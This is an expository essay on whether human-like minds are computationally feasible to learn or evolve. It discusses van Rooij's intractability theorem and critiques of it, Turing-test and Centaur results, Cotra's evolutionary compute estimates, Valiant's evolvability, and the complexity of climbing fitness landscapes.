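Inductive bias, a learning method's preference for some programs over others, is another obstacle to repairing the proof. A blind search through all programs of a given length would take exponential time, but nobody trains AI systems that way, and a method with suitable preferences might find a human-like program quickly. Guerzhoy accepts that we may never discover those preferences. But a theorem would have to show that no feasible method has them, and that would require evidence about the world and about people as well as complexity theory.

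van Rooij and colleagues seem to think that it helps that D is not completely arbitrary. According to Guerzhoy, both their paper and a thread that van Rooij posted on social media in 2023 imply that it matters that a computer must be able to sample from D in polynomial time. This restriction is reasonable, since human brains produce behaviour quickly. It excludes very little, however. Fast programs can also generate encrypted messages, parities and strings of gibberish, and the theorem needs only one unlearnable source among all of these.

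In *Combining Psychology With Artificial Intelligence*, van Rooij and Guest (2026) still cite their theorem as having shown that scaling AI systems up to human-level cognition is intractable, and write that the Sun will die before anyone creates AGI through machine learning. They do not answer the objection about D in the main text. In his taxonomy of sceptical arguments from the same year, Guerzhoy again describes the result as a proof that some easily sampled functions are unlearnable under standard assumptions. He adds that sceptics who think no physical process could feasibly produce human-level language have to explain how humans arose.

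Guerzhoy has the stronger argument. For the theorem to support the claim that a human-like mind cannot feasibly be learned from data, human behaviour would have to be as hard to learn as the hardest distribution a computer can generate. Van Rooij and colleagues give no argument that it is.

### How well do trained systems imitate people?

The theorem is no evidence about human behaviour, but van Rooij and colleagues also make a testable prediction. They write that the AI systems produced in practice "fail to meet the low standard set in the Ingenia Theorem". They set the standard low as a concession to Ingenia, and a hardness proof is more impressive if it shows that even a poor approximation is infeasible. But the standard is much too low to describe what machines can't do.

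Hardly any random string of 100 letters and spaces is something a person would say in conversation, so the chance level is practically zero. But a person might say "Sorry, could you repeat that?" in almost any conversation. A program that always gives this reply does far better than random choice, and a programmer can write it in one line without any training data. So human conversation is not one of the hard distributions under the researchers' own definition. They could raise the standard to exclude such programs, but they would first have to say what else counts as human-like, which is the definition Guerzhoy asked for.

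The Turing test sets a higher standard. In 2025 Cameron Jones and Benjamin Bergen of the University of California, San Diego, published *Large Language Models Pass the Turing Test*. Each judge spent five minutes exchanging typed messages with a person and a machine at the same time, then had to say which was the person. When the researchers told GPT-4.5, an OpenAI model, to play a young, introverted internet user, judges picked it as the human 73% of the time, so they found it more convincing than the real people. Judges picked the same model 36% of the time when it wasn't given that role. They picked ELIZA, a 1960s program that mostly turns its partner's statements into questions, 23% of the time.

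van Rooij and colleagues would call GPT-4.5 a very good decoy, and five minutes of small talk is certainly an easy test. Most of the judges were students or paid volunteers with no special training in unmasking machines. But a program that people choose over a real person in three conversations out of four is not operating at a level close to random choice.

The researchers' more serious prediction is that performance can't scale, because the resources needed will explode as situations get more complex. GPT-3, which OpenAI released in 2020, could take in about 2,000 tokens, or pieces of words, at a time. By 2024 Google's Gemini 1.5 could take in a million. If the resources needed for a useful model had doubled with every extra 100 tokens, they would have grown by a factor of about 2 to the power 10,000. Nothing like this exponential growth occurred over the 500-fold increase in length, although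 length alone is a crude measure of complexity, because models often use long texts less well than short ones.

*A foundation model to predict and capture human cognition* (Marcel Binz and colleagues, *Nature*, 2025) describes Centaur, a model trained to predict what individual people would choose in psychology experiments. This is a more exacting task than holding a conversation that seems human, since such a conversation can be unlike anything an actual person would have said. The team collected more than 10 million choices made by more than 60,000 people in 160 experiments, which included gambles, memory tasks and games in which players learn from experience which option pays best. They rewrote every session as plain text, with the instructions, what the participant saw and each choice. They then further trained the 70-billion-weight version of Llama 3.1 to predict the choices.

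To test Centaur, the researchers held back the data from a tenth of the participants. A standard score for predictions is the average of −ln p, where p is the probability the model gave to the choice the person made, and lower is better. Centaur scored 0.44, or a typical probability of about 64%. Llama without the extra training scored 0.58, or about 56%. The specialised models that psychologists had designed for individual experiments scored 0.56, or about 57%, and Centaur beat them in almost every experiment.

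These participants had taken part in the same experiments as the people in the training data, so the team also tested Centaur on modified experiments. In one, they replaced a story about spaceships with one about magic carpets. In another, they added a third option to a game that had always had two. They also tested Centaur on logical reasoning, which the training data didn't cover. It still predicted people's choices better than Llama did.

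Critics soon got Centaur to behave very unlike a person. Jeffrey Bowers of the University of Bristol and his colleagues gave it a memory test and reported that it could recall 256 digits, whereas most people manage about seven. It also produced reaction times of one millisecond, which no human nervous system can achieve. Wei Liu and Nai Ding of Zhejiang University replaced the instructions for some tasks with an instruction to always choose a particular letter. A person would do so, but on some tasks Centaur kept predicting the original participants' choices, which suggests that it relied partly on patterns in the sequence of choices rather than on understanding the task.

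Sabrina Namazova and colleagues raised a different problem in *Not Yet AlphaFold for the Mind* (2025). In the original tests, Centaur predicted each choice after seeing everything the person had actually done so far. When it had to go through a whole experiment by itself, its behaviour differed more from that of human participants. A model can predict the next step well and still drift away from human behaviour when it has to build on its own earlier choices.

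These failures fit the claim by van Rooij and colleagues that careful tests expose differences between machines and people, but not the explanation that learning human behaviour is intractable. Centaur's training data contained almost nothing about what happens when someone has to remember 256 digits, so training did little to make the model imitate people's failure at this task. Data from a wider range of memory tests might correct the error, whereas more data wouldn't make it feasible to predict the output of a secure cipher. Nobody has yet shown that more data would close every such gap between models and people, and there may be very many of them.

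van Rooij and Guest have another objection to models like Centaur, which doesn't depend on the theorem. People could predict the tides from tables long before anyone could explain them by the Moon's gravity, and nobody would call a tide table an explanation. A program that predicts human choices may likewise tell us little about how people make them. In an announcement by Radboud University, van Rooij warned psychologists not to treat AI as a "cheat code" for understanding the mind. That is sensible advice for psychologists. An engineer who wants a machine that acts like a person has a different aim, though, and can succeed without an explanation, just as sailors could use a tide table without knowing why it worked.

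## Does evolution's success show that intelligence is not too hard to find?

Nobody designed the human mind. Natural selection produced it, and many people take this as proof that finding a mind cannot require an astronomically long search. Their argument has four steps:

1. Natural selection is a search through possible organisms, and on Earth it had a limited amount of time and a limited number of organisms.
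2. It has no foresight. A mutation spreads if it helps its bearers to leave more offspring now, whatever it might lead to later.
3. This search produced human minds.
4. A search can therefore find a mind as good as ours without taking exponential time.

Supporters often say that evolution found a good approximation to intelligence. They mean a mind good enough to do what people do, which is all the argument needs. They don't mean one guaranteed to be close to the best possible mind, since nobody knows how far human minds fall short of that.

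The first three steps are standard biology. If anything, natural selection is a worse search method than most people imagine. The AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky (2007) illustrates this in *Evolutions Are Stupid (But Work Anyway)* with two textbook formulas. A mutation that gives its bearers 1 + s times as many children as everyone else has a probability of about 2s of spreading through the whole population, and this takes about 2 ln(N)/s generations in a population of N. Even a mutation that raises the number of children by 3%, a large advantage, dies out 94% of the time. If it does spread through a population of 100,000, it takes about 768 generations, or nearly 20,000 years for a species with 25-year generations.

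Parts that work only in combination take even longer to evolve. Suppose mutation B gives a 5% advantage, but only to individuals that also carry mutation A. While one individual in a hundred carries A, the average advantage of B is 0.05%, and its chance of spreading is 0.1%. In practice, A has to become common before B can spread. A programmer, by contrast, can design a mechanism with a hundred interdependent parts in an afternoon.

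The fourth step is the doubtful one, because it is a claim about how the length of a search grows, and the first three steps describe only a single search.

### An argument about proteins

People argued about this question in 2013, after Yudkowsky published a paper on whether a machine that improves itself would soon far surpass human intelligence. One reader wanted the paper to include more complexity theory, and suggested that AI would improve faster if there were a quick way to solve NP-complete problems, which apparently include protein folding. A protein is a chain of amino acids, which come in 20 standard kinds, and the shape it folds into largely determines what it does.

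In *New report*, the LessWrong thread that announced the paper, Yudkowsky replied that nothing that has physically happened on Earth can have been NP-hard. He gave the example of a sequence of 20,000 units that becomes more useful when one unit changes. Each unit can change into 19 others, which makes 380,000 variants. He argued that if trying 380,000 variants is enough to find the improvement, the problem wasn't NP-hard. He then noticed that he had mixed up proteins with genes. A unit of DNA can change into only three others, so there are 60,000 variants and the search is even shorter.

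Several commenters objected that NP-hard problems have easy instances. Anyone can solve three-variable SAT by hand, and theorists can construct NP-hard problems whose instances stay easy up to very large sizes. Another commenter added that NP-hardness describes how difficulty changes with scale, so evolution could well have solved particular instances of NP-hard problems. When someone remarked that they could solve the travelling salesman problem in their head for four stops, Yudkowsky conceded the point.

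The commenters were right about the definition, and no number of trials can show that an event in nature was or wasn't NP-hard. But Yudkowsky didn't need the term, because evolution's search for intelligence was short whatever class of problems it belongs to.

A better argument for the same conclusion came up elsewhere in the thread. Someone had suggested that, in the worst case, protein folding might behave like a secure hash function, where changing one symbol of the input produces an unrelated output. If it did, changing one amino acid would produce an unrelated shape, and mutation would almost never turn a useful protein into a slightly better one. Since mutation does produce slightly better proteins, similar chains of amino acids must often work about equally well. This is evidence about the real search space, and it doesn't depend on what "NP-hard" means.

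Neither argument explains where the first 20,000 units came from. Improving a sequence that already works takes little searching, but the evolutionary argument is about the whole search, from the first cells to humans.

### How many guesses were there?

*The geologic history of primary productivity* (Crockford et al., 2023) estimates that between 10³⁹ and 10⁴⁰ cells have ever lived on Earth, which gives a rough upper limit on the number of trials evolution has had. Counting every cell as a separate trial overstates the number, because nearly all cells are close copies of their parents, and cyanobacteria, which have little to do with human ancestry, probably outnumber every other group.

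If each of those cells had been a blind guess at a secret string of bits, all the cells in history could be expected to hit a target of about 133 bits, because there are 2ⁿ strings of n bits and 2¹³³ is about 10⁴⁰. A base pair of DNA holds two bits, so that is about 66 base pairs. The human genome has about three billion. Much of it could be different without doing any harm, but even if only one base pair in a thousand matters, that leaves three million, far more than blind guessing could have found.

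Finding a target of 1,000 bits takes about 2¹⁰⁰⁰, or 10³⁰¹, guesses if a guess has no fitness unless every bit is right. If every correct bit raises fitness a little, the search can instead use a simple procedure called hill climbing, which starts with a random string and copies it repeatedly. Each bit has a 1 in 1,000 chance of flipping at each copy, and the copy replaces the original if it is at least as fit.

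When k bits are still wrong, the chance that a copy corrects one of them and changes nothing else is about k in 2,718. Correcting the last wrong bit therefore takes up to about 2,718 copies, the one before it about half as many, and so on. A random string starts with about 500 wrong bits, and correcting them all takes fewer than 19,000 copies, which is less than the number of cells in a bacterial colony too small to see.

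Many possibilities lie between these extremes. For example, fitness might rise only when a whole group of bits is right. A search that keeps the finished groups and guesses at the next one would need roughly the following number of trials.

| Fitness rises when | Trials for a 1,000-bit target |
|---|---|
| Any single bit is right | Fewer than 19,000 |
| A group of 20 bits is right | 50 million |
| A group of 200 bits is right | 10⁶¹ |
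| All 1,000 bits are right | 10³⁰¹ |

The 133-bit limit therefore applies only to a single jump made without selection. A path of any length is feasible if its steps are small enough and each one improves fitness or at least does not reduce it.

Biologists picture this as a fitness landscape, the set of all possible genotypes, each with its fitness and linked to the genotypes one mutation away. Natural selection is a local search on this landscape, which moves in small steps and keeps changes that improve fitness. It produced intelligence in a very limited number of trials, so either the landscape around our ancestors had a great deal of structure, with usable paths leading to higher fitness, or something extremely improbable happened.

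### What follows and what doesn't

A human-level mind can run on feasible resources, since a human brain weighs about 1.4 kilograms and uses about as much power as a dim light bulb. This would be true even if evolution had produced the brain mostly by luck.

Unless luck explains evolution's success, it also follows that local search could reach a human-level mind with the resources of one planet. This contradicts the view that minds are scattered among the possible programs with nothing nearby to show that a search is getting closer.

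Evolution's success doesn't show that finding minds is tractable as a class of problems. At one combination a second, a thief can try every combination of a bicycle lock with four dials in less than three hours. Each extra dial makes the work take ten times as long, so a lock with 12 dials would take more than 30,000 years. The thief's success with four dials is compatible with this exponential growth. Similarly, the evolution of human minds gives us one point on a curve, and we can draw both exponential and polynomial curves through any single point. We also can't infer from success in Earth's environments how hard it would be to find minds suited to very different ones.

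Step 4 of the argument is therefore badly worded. Evolution shows that finding a human-level mind took no more trials than Earth had, but not how the number of trials would grow for better minds or other worlds.

### Either P = NP or a miracle?

In his taxonomy of sceptics' arguments, Guerzhoy uses the same history to present them with a dilemma. He supposes that if P ≠ NP, producing organisms with human-level language is intractable. A physical process on Earth did produce such organisms, so he argues that either P = NP or an exponentially unlikely event took place here, perhaps one that we observe only because we wouldn't exist otherwise. He thinks it is clearly much better to doubt that P ≠ NP, which is only somewhat uncommon among experts, than to believe in an exponentially unlikely event.

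A sceptic can reply that evolution needed neither a miracle nor a fast algorithm for NP-complete problems, because a problem can be hard in general and still be feasible at human size. Suppose that finding a mind of level n takes 2ⁿ trials and that humans are at level 100. The problem is then intractable as n grows, but reaching our level takes only about 10³⁰ trials, and about 10⁴⁰ cells have lived. Alternatively, the problem on Earth may have been an easy instance of a hard problem, just as a 2-SAT formula is an easy instance of SAT.

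Guerzhoy could reply that by "intractable" he means that producing humans would have taken more trials than Earth had. This excludes the first escape, but it also makes P versus NP irrelevant to what happened. Natural selection works through small random changes and differences in reproduction, so even if a fast algorithm for SAT exists, natural selection doesn't run it. A proof that P = NP would undermine a sceptic's reason for thinking the problem intractable, which is part of Guerzhoy's point, but it wouldn't explain how evolution succeeded without the fast algorithm. On this reading, the only remaining explanation is that an unlikely event occurred.

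The dilemma still has some force, because a sceptic who takes the third option accepts that a blind local search on one planet could find a human-level mind. To go on claiming that engineers can't build one, the sceptic has to argue that a planet's worth of trials is far more than engineers can run. That may be true, but it is a claim about quantities, and no theorem about growth rates can establish it.

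### Was the work done in advance?

The computer scientist Eric Baum draws a less encouraging lesson from the same history. In *What Is Thought?* (2004), he argues that a mind is a compact program that exploits the structure of the world, and that finding such a program is computationally very hard. Evolution did most of the computation over an enormous number of lives, and the result is in our DNA. A child learns to talk in a few years because the genome supplies a strong inductive bias, which leaves comparatively little to learn. On this view, the speed of human learning is almost no evidence of how hard it is to find a mind, because most of the search was finished before the child was born.

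The size of the genome is consistent with this. The genome holds about 750 megabytes, or six billion bits, while the brain has at least 10¹⁴ synapses, the connections between its cells. That is more than 16,000 synapses for every bit, so the genome can't be a list of connections. It has to be more like a short recipe for growing a brain that can learn. In *Forecasting TAI with biological anchors*, Ajeya Cotra (2020) describes evolution as searching among compact genomes that code for large brains, a much smaller space than that of all possible large brains. She also mentions things babies may know in some form from birth, including what faces look like, how human languages are structured and that objects have edges.

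Machines that start without this inheritance do need more experience, as Baum would expect. GPT-3 learned from 300 billion tokens of text, which Cotra calculates would take a person about 100 lifetimes to read at normal speed. But 100 lifetimes is tiny compared with the history of life, and it was enough for GPT-3 to learn to write grammatical English. One explanation is that much of what evolution built into us can be relearned from relatively little experience. Another is that GPT-3 benefited from evolution indirectly, because people with evolved minds wrote all of its training text. Both are probably partly true, but nobody knows how much each contributes.

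Baum agrees that local search, in the form of evolution, reached a human-level mind with feasible resources, but he disagrees about whether to call that search hard. It used a whole biosphere for a billion years, which makes it hard by any ordinary standard, even if it was nowhere near exponential in the size of the genome. He is right to warn against overlooking the resources it used. Whether engineers would need as much is a separate question.

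### What would it cost engineers?

Cotra estimated how much computation evolution used. She wrote her report for Open Philanthropy, a grant-making foundation, to forecast when developers could afford to train "transformative" AI, meaning AI with at least as much impact as the Industrial Revolution. For one estimate, she assumed that engineers' methods are about as efficient as natural selection, and so would need as much computation as all the nervous systems in our evolutionary history performed. Her median estimate was about 10⁴¹ operations, where an operation is one step of arithmetic, such as adding or multiplying two numbers.

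The figure is the product of three rough guesses set out in *Revisiting the Evolution Anchor in the Biological Anchors Report* (Ahuja and Schmidt, 2023). The first neurons appeared about a billion years ago, or roughly 10¹⁶ seconds. About 10²¹ animals with neurons were alive at any time. The average one performed about 10⁴ operations a second, roughly as many as a nematode, a type of worm that is usually tiny.

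We can also use these guesses to estimate the number of trials and the computation in each. If the average animal lived for 12 days, or about a million seconds, then around 10³¹ animals have lived, and each performed about 10¹⁰ operations. Engineers could save computation by running fewer trials or by using fewer operations in each.

For comparison, the largest training run listed by Epoch AI, a research group that tracks such figures, used about 5 × 10²⁶ operations to train Grok 4, a model from Elon Musk's company xAI. This run was already the record in September 2025, according to RAND Forecasting Initiative's *Will a U.S. or non-U.S. entity train an artificial intelligence model* (2025), which notes that developers often keep the exact amounts secret. Epoch AI also finds that training computation for leading language models has grown about fivefold a year since 2020. At that rate, the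 largest runs of late 2026 would use about 2.5 × 10²⁷ operations, still only a 40-trillionth of Cotra's figure for evolution.

| | Operations |
|---|---|
| One human brain over 32 years (Cotra) | 10²⁴ |
| Grok 4, largest known training run (Epoch AI) | 5 × 10²⁶ |
| Largest runs of late 2026, if growth continued | 2.5 × 10²⁷ |
| All nervous systems since the first neurons (Cotra) | 10⁴¹ |

If training runs kept growing fivefold a year, they would take almost 20 more years to reach 10⁴¹ operations, and chip factories and power stations probably could not keep up for that long. Lee (2025), in *Today's largest data center can do more than 20 GPT-4-scale training runs*, calculated that the largest data centre in December 2025 could carry out more than 20 training runs the size of GPT-4's in a month, and expected that number to more than double by the end of 2026. That would be roughly 10²⁷ operations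 a month, and at that rate 10⁴¹ operations would take about eight trillion years.

So if engineers had to repeat evolution operation by operation, the sceptic would be right that a planet's resources are out of reach for now. Cotra didn't expect them to have to, and gave this estimate a weight of only 10% in her forecast. She relied mainly on extrapolations from existing neural networks, which gave medians between 10³¹ and 10³⁸.

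### Why engineers may need less

Much of the computation in Cotra's total did nothing to make anything more intelligent. Natural selection also works on immune systems, digestion and camouflage, and most of the 10²¹ animals were tiny creatures from lineages that didn't lead to us. Most useful mutations were lost too, since even one that gives a 3% advantage fails to spread 94% of the time. And an improvement in one species doesn't help another, whereas a programmer who finds a better method can share it the same day.

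Engineers also have better ways of searching. In the 1,000-bit example, hill climbing tests one altered copy at a time and reveals only whether it is better or worse. Gradient descent adjusts every weight in a neural network at once. For a network with billions of weights, this is an enormous advantage when the landscape is smooth enough to have a useful slope. Some landscapes have no useful slope, including those of parity functions such as the lamp with the hidden group of switches.

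People can also plan several steps ahead. Wheels are very efficient, but biologists know of only three cases in which evolution produced a freely rotating one, because the intermediate stages are seldom useful. Yudkowsky (2013) generalises from this example in *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics*, arguing that random mutation and selection will get stuck in places where foresight and abstract reasoning can continue, and that the reverse will hardly ever happen. At each stage, then, building intelligence should be easier for engineers than for evolution, although evolution has a long head start.

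This is plausible as a claim about how many attempts each needs. It is weaker as a claim about cost, because evolution ran its trials in parallel across a whole planet, while engineers have to pay for theirs. Yudkowsky writes that a problem can't be very hard in an absolute sense if natural selection solves it in 10¹⁰⁰ tries. But if the solution depended on a rare coincidence that insight couldn't help find, engineers would need about as many tries, which is more than they could ever run. His claim holds only where engineers can use intelligence in place of trials, as they can with wheels.

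Finally, engineers can study what evolution produced. Yudkowsky points out that if some ability proves mysteriously hard to build, we can take mice apart to study it. So far developers have relied much more on text. No training run has come close to 10⁴¹ operations, yet AI models have already proved theorems that had defeated human mathematicians for decades. These systems aren't human-like in every respect, but they show that developing much of what minds do takes far less computation than Cotra's figure.

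### Why engineers may need more

The figure of 10⁴¹ counts only the computation in animals' brains. Engineers who wanted to rerun evolution on a computer would also have to simulate the world in which those animals found food, escaped predators or were caught, and raised young. In *A concern about the “evolutionary anchor” of Ajeya Cotra’s report*, Nuño Sempere (2022) doubts the details of Cotra's estimate, but he believes that a rerun of evolution would very probably produce something as intelligent as humans.

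How much computation the simulation would add depends on how detailed it has to be. Ahuja and Schmidt collected several proposals. Sempere's figures add so little that the total stays at 10⁴¹, while a molecule-by-molecule simulation of the whole Earth would take about 10⁶⁰ operations. Ege Erdil instead obtained 10⁴⁵ by assuming that all the energy the Earth has received from the Sun drove computation at the highest efficiency that physics allows. Ahuja and Schmidt repeated his calculation with the efficiency of a human body, and then of a human brain, and got 2 × 10⁴⁰ and 6 × 10⁴⁰, slightly less than Cotra's estimate.

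The molecular figure is of little practical interest. An animal's survival doesn't depend on the position of every molecule around it, and game designers don't simulate forests atom by atom. Engineers can also let their systems learn from recordings of the real world, or act in it. But some tests take years, such as finding out whether a plan for a company or a friendship worked, and a simulation can only shorten them if it models the people involved accurately.

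Jennifer Lin, whose review Ahuja and Schmidt summarise, also points out that rerunning evolution requires a space of possible designs comparable to the one evolution explored. A genome of 750 megabytes produces a working brain only because cells interpret it in a particular way that itself evolved. Cotra doubts that researchers could quickly invent a similarly compact code for minds, and says that even then, today's training methods might not be able to search it. A thousand-bit target is easy to find when each bit counts separately, but finding the same target can be hopeless in a different code. If biological development happens to make good brains unusually easy to reach by small changes, engineers who start from a worse code could need far more trials than evolution did.

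Earth may also have been lucky. If most planets with a similar history never produce intelligent life, the computation performed on this one is much less than the average needed to produce it once. Erdil's correction for this raises Cotra's estimate by a factor of up to a million, to 10⁴⁷ operations.

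## What can evolution find in a reasonable time?

Whether Earth needed luck to produce minds depends partly on what natural selection usually finds. Several groups of theorists have modeled evolution as an algorithm and asked which targets it can reach in polynomial time. They have found some that selection reaches quickly and others that would take far longer than life on Earth has existed.

### Evolution as a kind of learning

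Leslie Valiant proposed the best-known theory of this kind in 2007, under the name "evolvability". In his model an organism is a rule for responding to circumstances. Imagine a bacterium that senses n chemicals, each of which may be present or absent, and either makes an enzyme or doesn't. For every combination of chemicals one of these responses is better, and the ideal rule f always picks it. The performance of a bacterium with rule r is

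Perf(r) = Σ D(x) · f(x) · r(x)

The sum runs over all combinations x, and D(x) is how often x occurs. The values of f(x) and r(x) are 1 for making the enzyme and −1 for not making it. A bacterium that always responds correctly scores 1, one that is always wrong scores −1, and one that responds at random scores 0 on average.

In each generation the bacterium has a limited number of mutant offspring. Each meets a limited number of situations, which give only a rough estimate of its performance. If some mutants do noticeably better than their parent, one of them replaces it. Otherwise, a mutant that does about as well may replace it. Valiant calls a class of rules evolvable if, for some way of encoding and mutating rules, this process gets within any chosen distance ε of a perfect score with high probability, whichever rule in the class is ideal and wherever the search starts. The numbers of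 generations, mutants and situations must all be polynomial in n and 1/ε.

One evolvable class is the monotone conjunctions, which are rules such as "make the enzyme when chemicals 1, 2 and 3 are all present". Valiant proved this for a world in which each chemical is present half the time, independently of the others. Mutations can add a chemical to the rule, remove one, or swap one for another. Each rule in this table is one mutation away from the rule above it.

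| When the bacterium makes the enzyme | Correct responses |
|---|---|
| Always | 12.5% |
| When 4 is present | 50% |
| When 1 and 4 are present | 75% |
| When 1 and 2 are present | 87.5% |
| When 1, 2 and 3 are present | 100% |

Every mutation brings a noticeable improvement. Even the first one helps, although it adds the wrong chemical, because a bacterium that always makes the enzyme wastes it most of the time. Longer conjunctions are no harder to evolve, since evolution only has to come close to the ideal rule. If that rule requires 30 chemicals, the enzyme is useful in about one in a billion situations, so a bacterium that makes it only when ten arbitrary chemicals are present already responds correctly 99.9% of the time.

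Parities are not evolvable. In a parity, the ideal rule is to make the enzyme when an odd number of the chemicals in a hidden group are present. As with the lamp and its switches, a rule that is almost right scores no better than a random guess. More elaborate rules hardly help, because no rule scores above 0.01 on more than 10,000 different parities. With 100 chemicals there are 2¹⁰⁰ parities, and a search would have to test around 10²⁶ rules to have a good chance of finding one that scores above 0.01. Up to 10⁴⁰ cells have lived on Earth, so life could conceivably have tested that many. With 200 chemicals, the search would have to test around 10⁵⁶ rules, far more than the number of cells that have ever lived.

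In 2008 Vitaly Feldman proved that a class of rules is evolvable in this model exactly when it can be learned in polynomial time by a learner that never sees individual examples. The learner can only propose a rule and receive an estimate of how well it agrees with the ideal one, which theorists call a correlational statistical query. It is simple to show that every evolvable class can be learned this way, since the learner can imitate evolution by asking for the score of each mutant. For the converse, Feldman designed organisms whose genomes record the answers to earlier queries, so that selection carries out the learner's program. The equivalence explains why parities are not evolvable, since learning them by solving equations requires individual examples and selection responds only to an overall score.

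In 2010, Varun Kanade, Valiant and Jennifer Wortman Vaughan extended the model by showing that evolvable classes remain evolvable when the ideal rule slowly changes. A year later, Kanade showed that mixing the genes of two parents can greatly reduce the number of generations needed to evolve conjunctions, though it requires a larger population. Also in 2011, Feldman settled an open question by proving that no scheme of mutations can evolve conjunctions under every possible distribution of circumstances, so evolution's success depends on the environment even for these very simple rules.

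The model makes evolution easier by allowing any encoding and any scheme of mutations, including ones that no cell could use. But it also requires the scheme to work for every rule in the class, whereas the evolution of minds had to work only once. Biologists have mostly ignored the model. Kaznatcheev (2013), in *Complexity of evolutionary equilibria in static fitness landscapes*, attributed this to its unfamiliar language, and applied complexity theory to fitness landscapes, which biologists were already using.

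### Genes that interact

A fitness landscape is easy to climb when the best version of each gene doesn't depend on the other genes. If there are n genes with two versions each, every uphill path then reaches the top in at most n steps.

Real genes often interact, which biologists call epistasis. Suppose gene A makes an enzyme that digests a sugar, and gene B makes a channel that lets the sugar into the cell. If the channel is also useful for other reasons, B helps on its own, while A wastes energy without B and is an advantage with it. This is sign epistasis, and a population can still evolve both genes by acquiring B first. If the channel is instead harmful on its own, each gene hurts without the other, but both together help. This is reciprocal sign epistasis, and it can leave a population stuck on a low peak, meaning a genotype that no single mutation improves. It doesn't always, because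 a mutation in a third gene may open a route to a higher peak.

Stuart Kauffman and his colleagues introduced a standard model of such interactions, the NK model, in the 1980s. Each of n genes contributes an amount to fitness that depends on its own version and those of K other genes, and a genotype's fitness is the sum of these contributions. When K is 0, there is no epistasis. As K rises, landscapes can become more rugged.

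Other researchers had already shown that finding the highest peak of an NK landscape is NP-hard when K is 2 or more. This didn't much trouble biologists, who had never supposed that evolution finds the highest peak. But they did generally assume that it soon reaches a nearby one, and Kaznatcheev challenged that assumption.

### When even a low peak is out of reach

The relevant complexity class is polynomial local search, or PLS. Solving a problem in PLS means finding a candidate solution with no better neighbour. An algorithm can quickly find a starting candidate, score any candidate, and either find a better neighbour or confirm that there isn't one. Each step is quick, but the search may take an enormous number of steps. The hardest problems in the class are called PLS-complete, and a fast algorithm for any one of them would give fast algorithms for every problem in PLS. Most theorists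 think that no such algorithm exists, although nobody has proved it.

A PLS-complete problem is probably not NP-hard. David Johnson, Christos Papadimitriou and Mihalis Yannakakis, who defined PLS in 1988, showed that if one were, every "no" answer to an NP problem would have evidence that could be checked quickly, as every "yes" answer does. Theorists don't expect that.

Kaznatcheev proved that finding any peak of an NK landscape is PLS-complete when K is 2 or more. The proof starts from weighted 2-SAT, in which the score of a setting of the variables is the total weight of the clauses it satisfies. Satisfying every clause is easy when it is possible, but finding a setting that can't be improved by changing one variable is PLS-complete.

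To turn this problem into a landscape, we create one gene for every variable and one for every clause. The gene for a clause "a or b" with weight 5 adds 5 to fitness if a or b is true, and another 1 if the clause gene is switched on. This contribution depends on the clause gene and two other genes, so K is 2. Switching on a clause gene always adds 1, so all the clause genes are on at every peak, and the rest of the fitness is the score of the setting. Each peak therefore gives a setting that cannot be improved by changing any one variable. Any method that could reach a peak quickly on every such landscape would also solve weighted 2-SAT quickly.

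If PLS-complete problems are intractable, there are fitness landscapes on which no evolutionary mechanism that a computer can simulate in polynomial time will reach a local peak in polynomial time. The limit covers sexual reproduction, random drift and any undiscovered mechanism that can be simulated this way. Even without that assumption, a population that only moves uphill can need exponentially many steps. Some NK landscapes with K = 2 have starting genotypes from which every uphill path to a peak takes at least 2^(cn) steps, where n is the number of loci and c is a positive constant.

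### The long way up

A climb can be long even when the landscape has only one peak and a short path leads to it. Suppose there are three genes with versions 0 and 1, and the eight genotypes, from least to most fit, are

000, 100, 110, 010, 011, 111, 101, 001

The peak, 001, is a single mutation away from 000. But each genotype in the list is also a single mutation away from the next, so a population can climb through all eight in seven steps. It takes this route if the mutation that spreads is always the one with the smallest advantage. The first two genes make three changes between them, then the third gene changes. This reverses what selection favours in the first two, so they change back.

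To add a fourth gene, we write out the list with a 0 at the end of every genotype, then write the list again in reverse order with a 1 at the end of each. The long climb now takes 15 steps, although the new peak, 0001, is again one mutation from the start. Each further gene roughly doubles the length of the climb, and with 100 genes it takes about 10³⁰ steps. No pair of genes in this landscape has reciprocal sign epistasis, so there are no lower peaks where evolution could get stuck.

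A population would have to be very unlucky to climb this way. If it always took the fittest mutant, it would go from 000 straight to the peak. But on other single-peaked landscapes, less contrived rules are also slow. Kaznatcheev showed this using a theorem that Jiří Matoušek and Tibor Szabó had proved about the simplex algorithm, which businesses use to plan production. On some landscapes without reciprocal sign epistasis, a population that takes random uphill steps will almost certainly need at least e^(c·n^(1/3)) steps to reach the peak, for some fixed c above zero. If c were 1, that would be about 22,000 steps for 1,000 genes and about 10⁴³ for a million genes. Yet every genotype on these landscapes has an uphill path to the peak of at most n steps.

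### Which landscapes are easy?

Since then, researchers have looked for features that rule out such long climbs. One is a pattern of gene interactions with no closed loops. If we draw a line between every two genes that interact and the lines form a tree, then every uphill path has at most n(n + 1)/2 steps, where n is the number of genes. For 1,000 genes, this is about half a million steps.

*When is local search both effective and efficient?* (Kaznatcheev and Vazquez Alferez, 2024) describes a larger family of easy landscapes, called conditionally smooth. The genes in these landscapes have an order of priority, in which some genes may share a place. Once all the genes that come before a given gene have their best versions, one version of that gene is best, whatever the remaining genes are. If 1,000 genes fill ten places in the order, with 100 genes in each, a population taking random uphill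 steps needs fewer than 30,000 steps on average to reach the peak.

Surprisingly, always taking the fittest mutant can be much slower than taking random steps on these landscapes. In one family with 7n genes, it takes at least 2ⁿ steps. There is always at least one incorrect gene whose predecessors are all correct, and random steps soon correct it. But correcting it may bring only a small gain, so a population that always takes the largest gain can spend an exponentially long time changing other genes first. The speed of evolution therefore depends on both the landscape and how the population moves across it.

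At the other extreme, *All ascents exponential from valued constraint graphs of pathwidth three* (Kaznatcheev and Volgering, 2026) constructs landscapes on which no uphill-only method can reach the peak in a reasonable time. The genes come in blocks of eight, linked in a chain. From a particular starting genotype, only one mutation is beneficial at each step, so there is only one way up. The first block changes ten times, but it pauses twice along the way, each time until the rest of the chain has gone through its entire sequence. One block takes 10 steps, two take 30 and three take 70. With 50 blocks, or 400 genes, the climb takes about 10¹⁶ steps.

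The genes in this construction interact so sparsely that a computer with a full description of the landscape could find the highest peak quickly, by working along the chain and keeping track of a few genes at a time. So engineers who understand a landscape can sometimes find a peak that a search moving only uphill would not reach in a reasonable time. Nobody has such a description of the landscape of possible minds, but partial knowledge might still let engineers take shortcuts that evolution couldn't.

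All these constructions are worst cases, with effects chosen to make the climb long. Nobody knows how often nature produces similar landscapes, because mapping one means measuring each of its 2ⁿ genotypes separately. Of 12 experimental studies that Kaznatcheev mentions, half covered only four or five sites in the genome. Some of the measured landscapes had one peak, while one from a gene of the malaria parasite had two.

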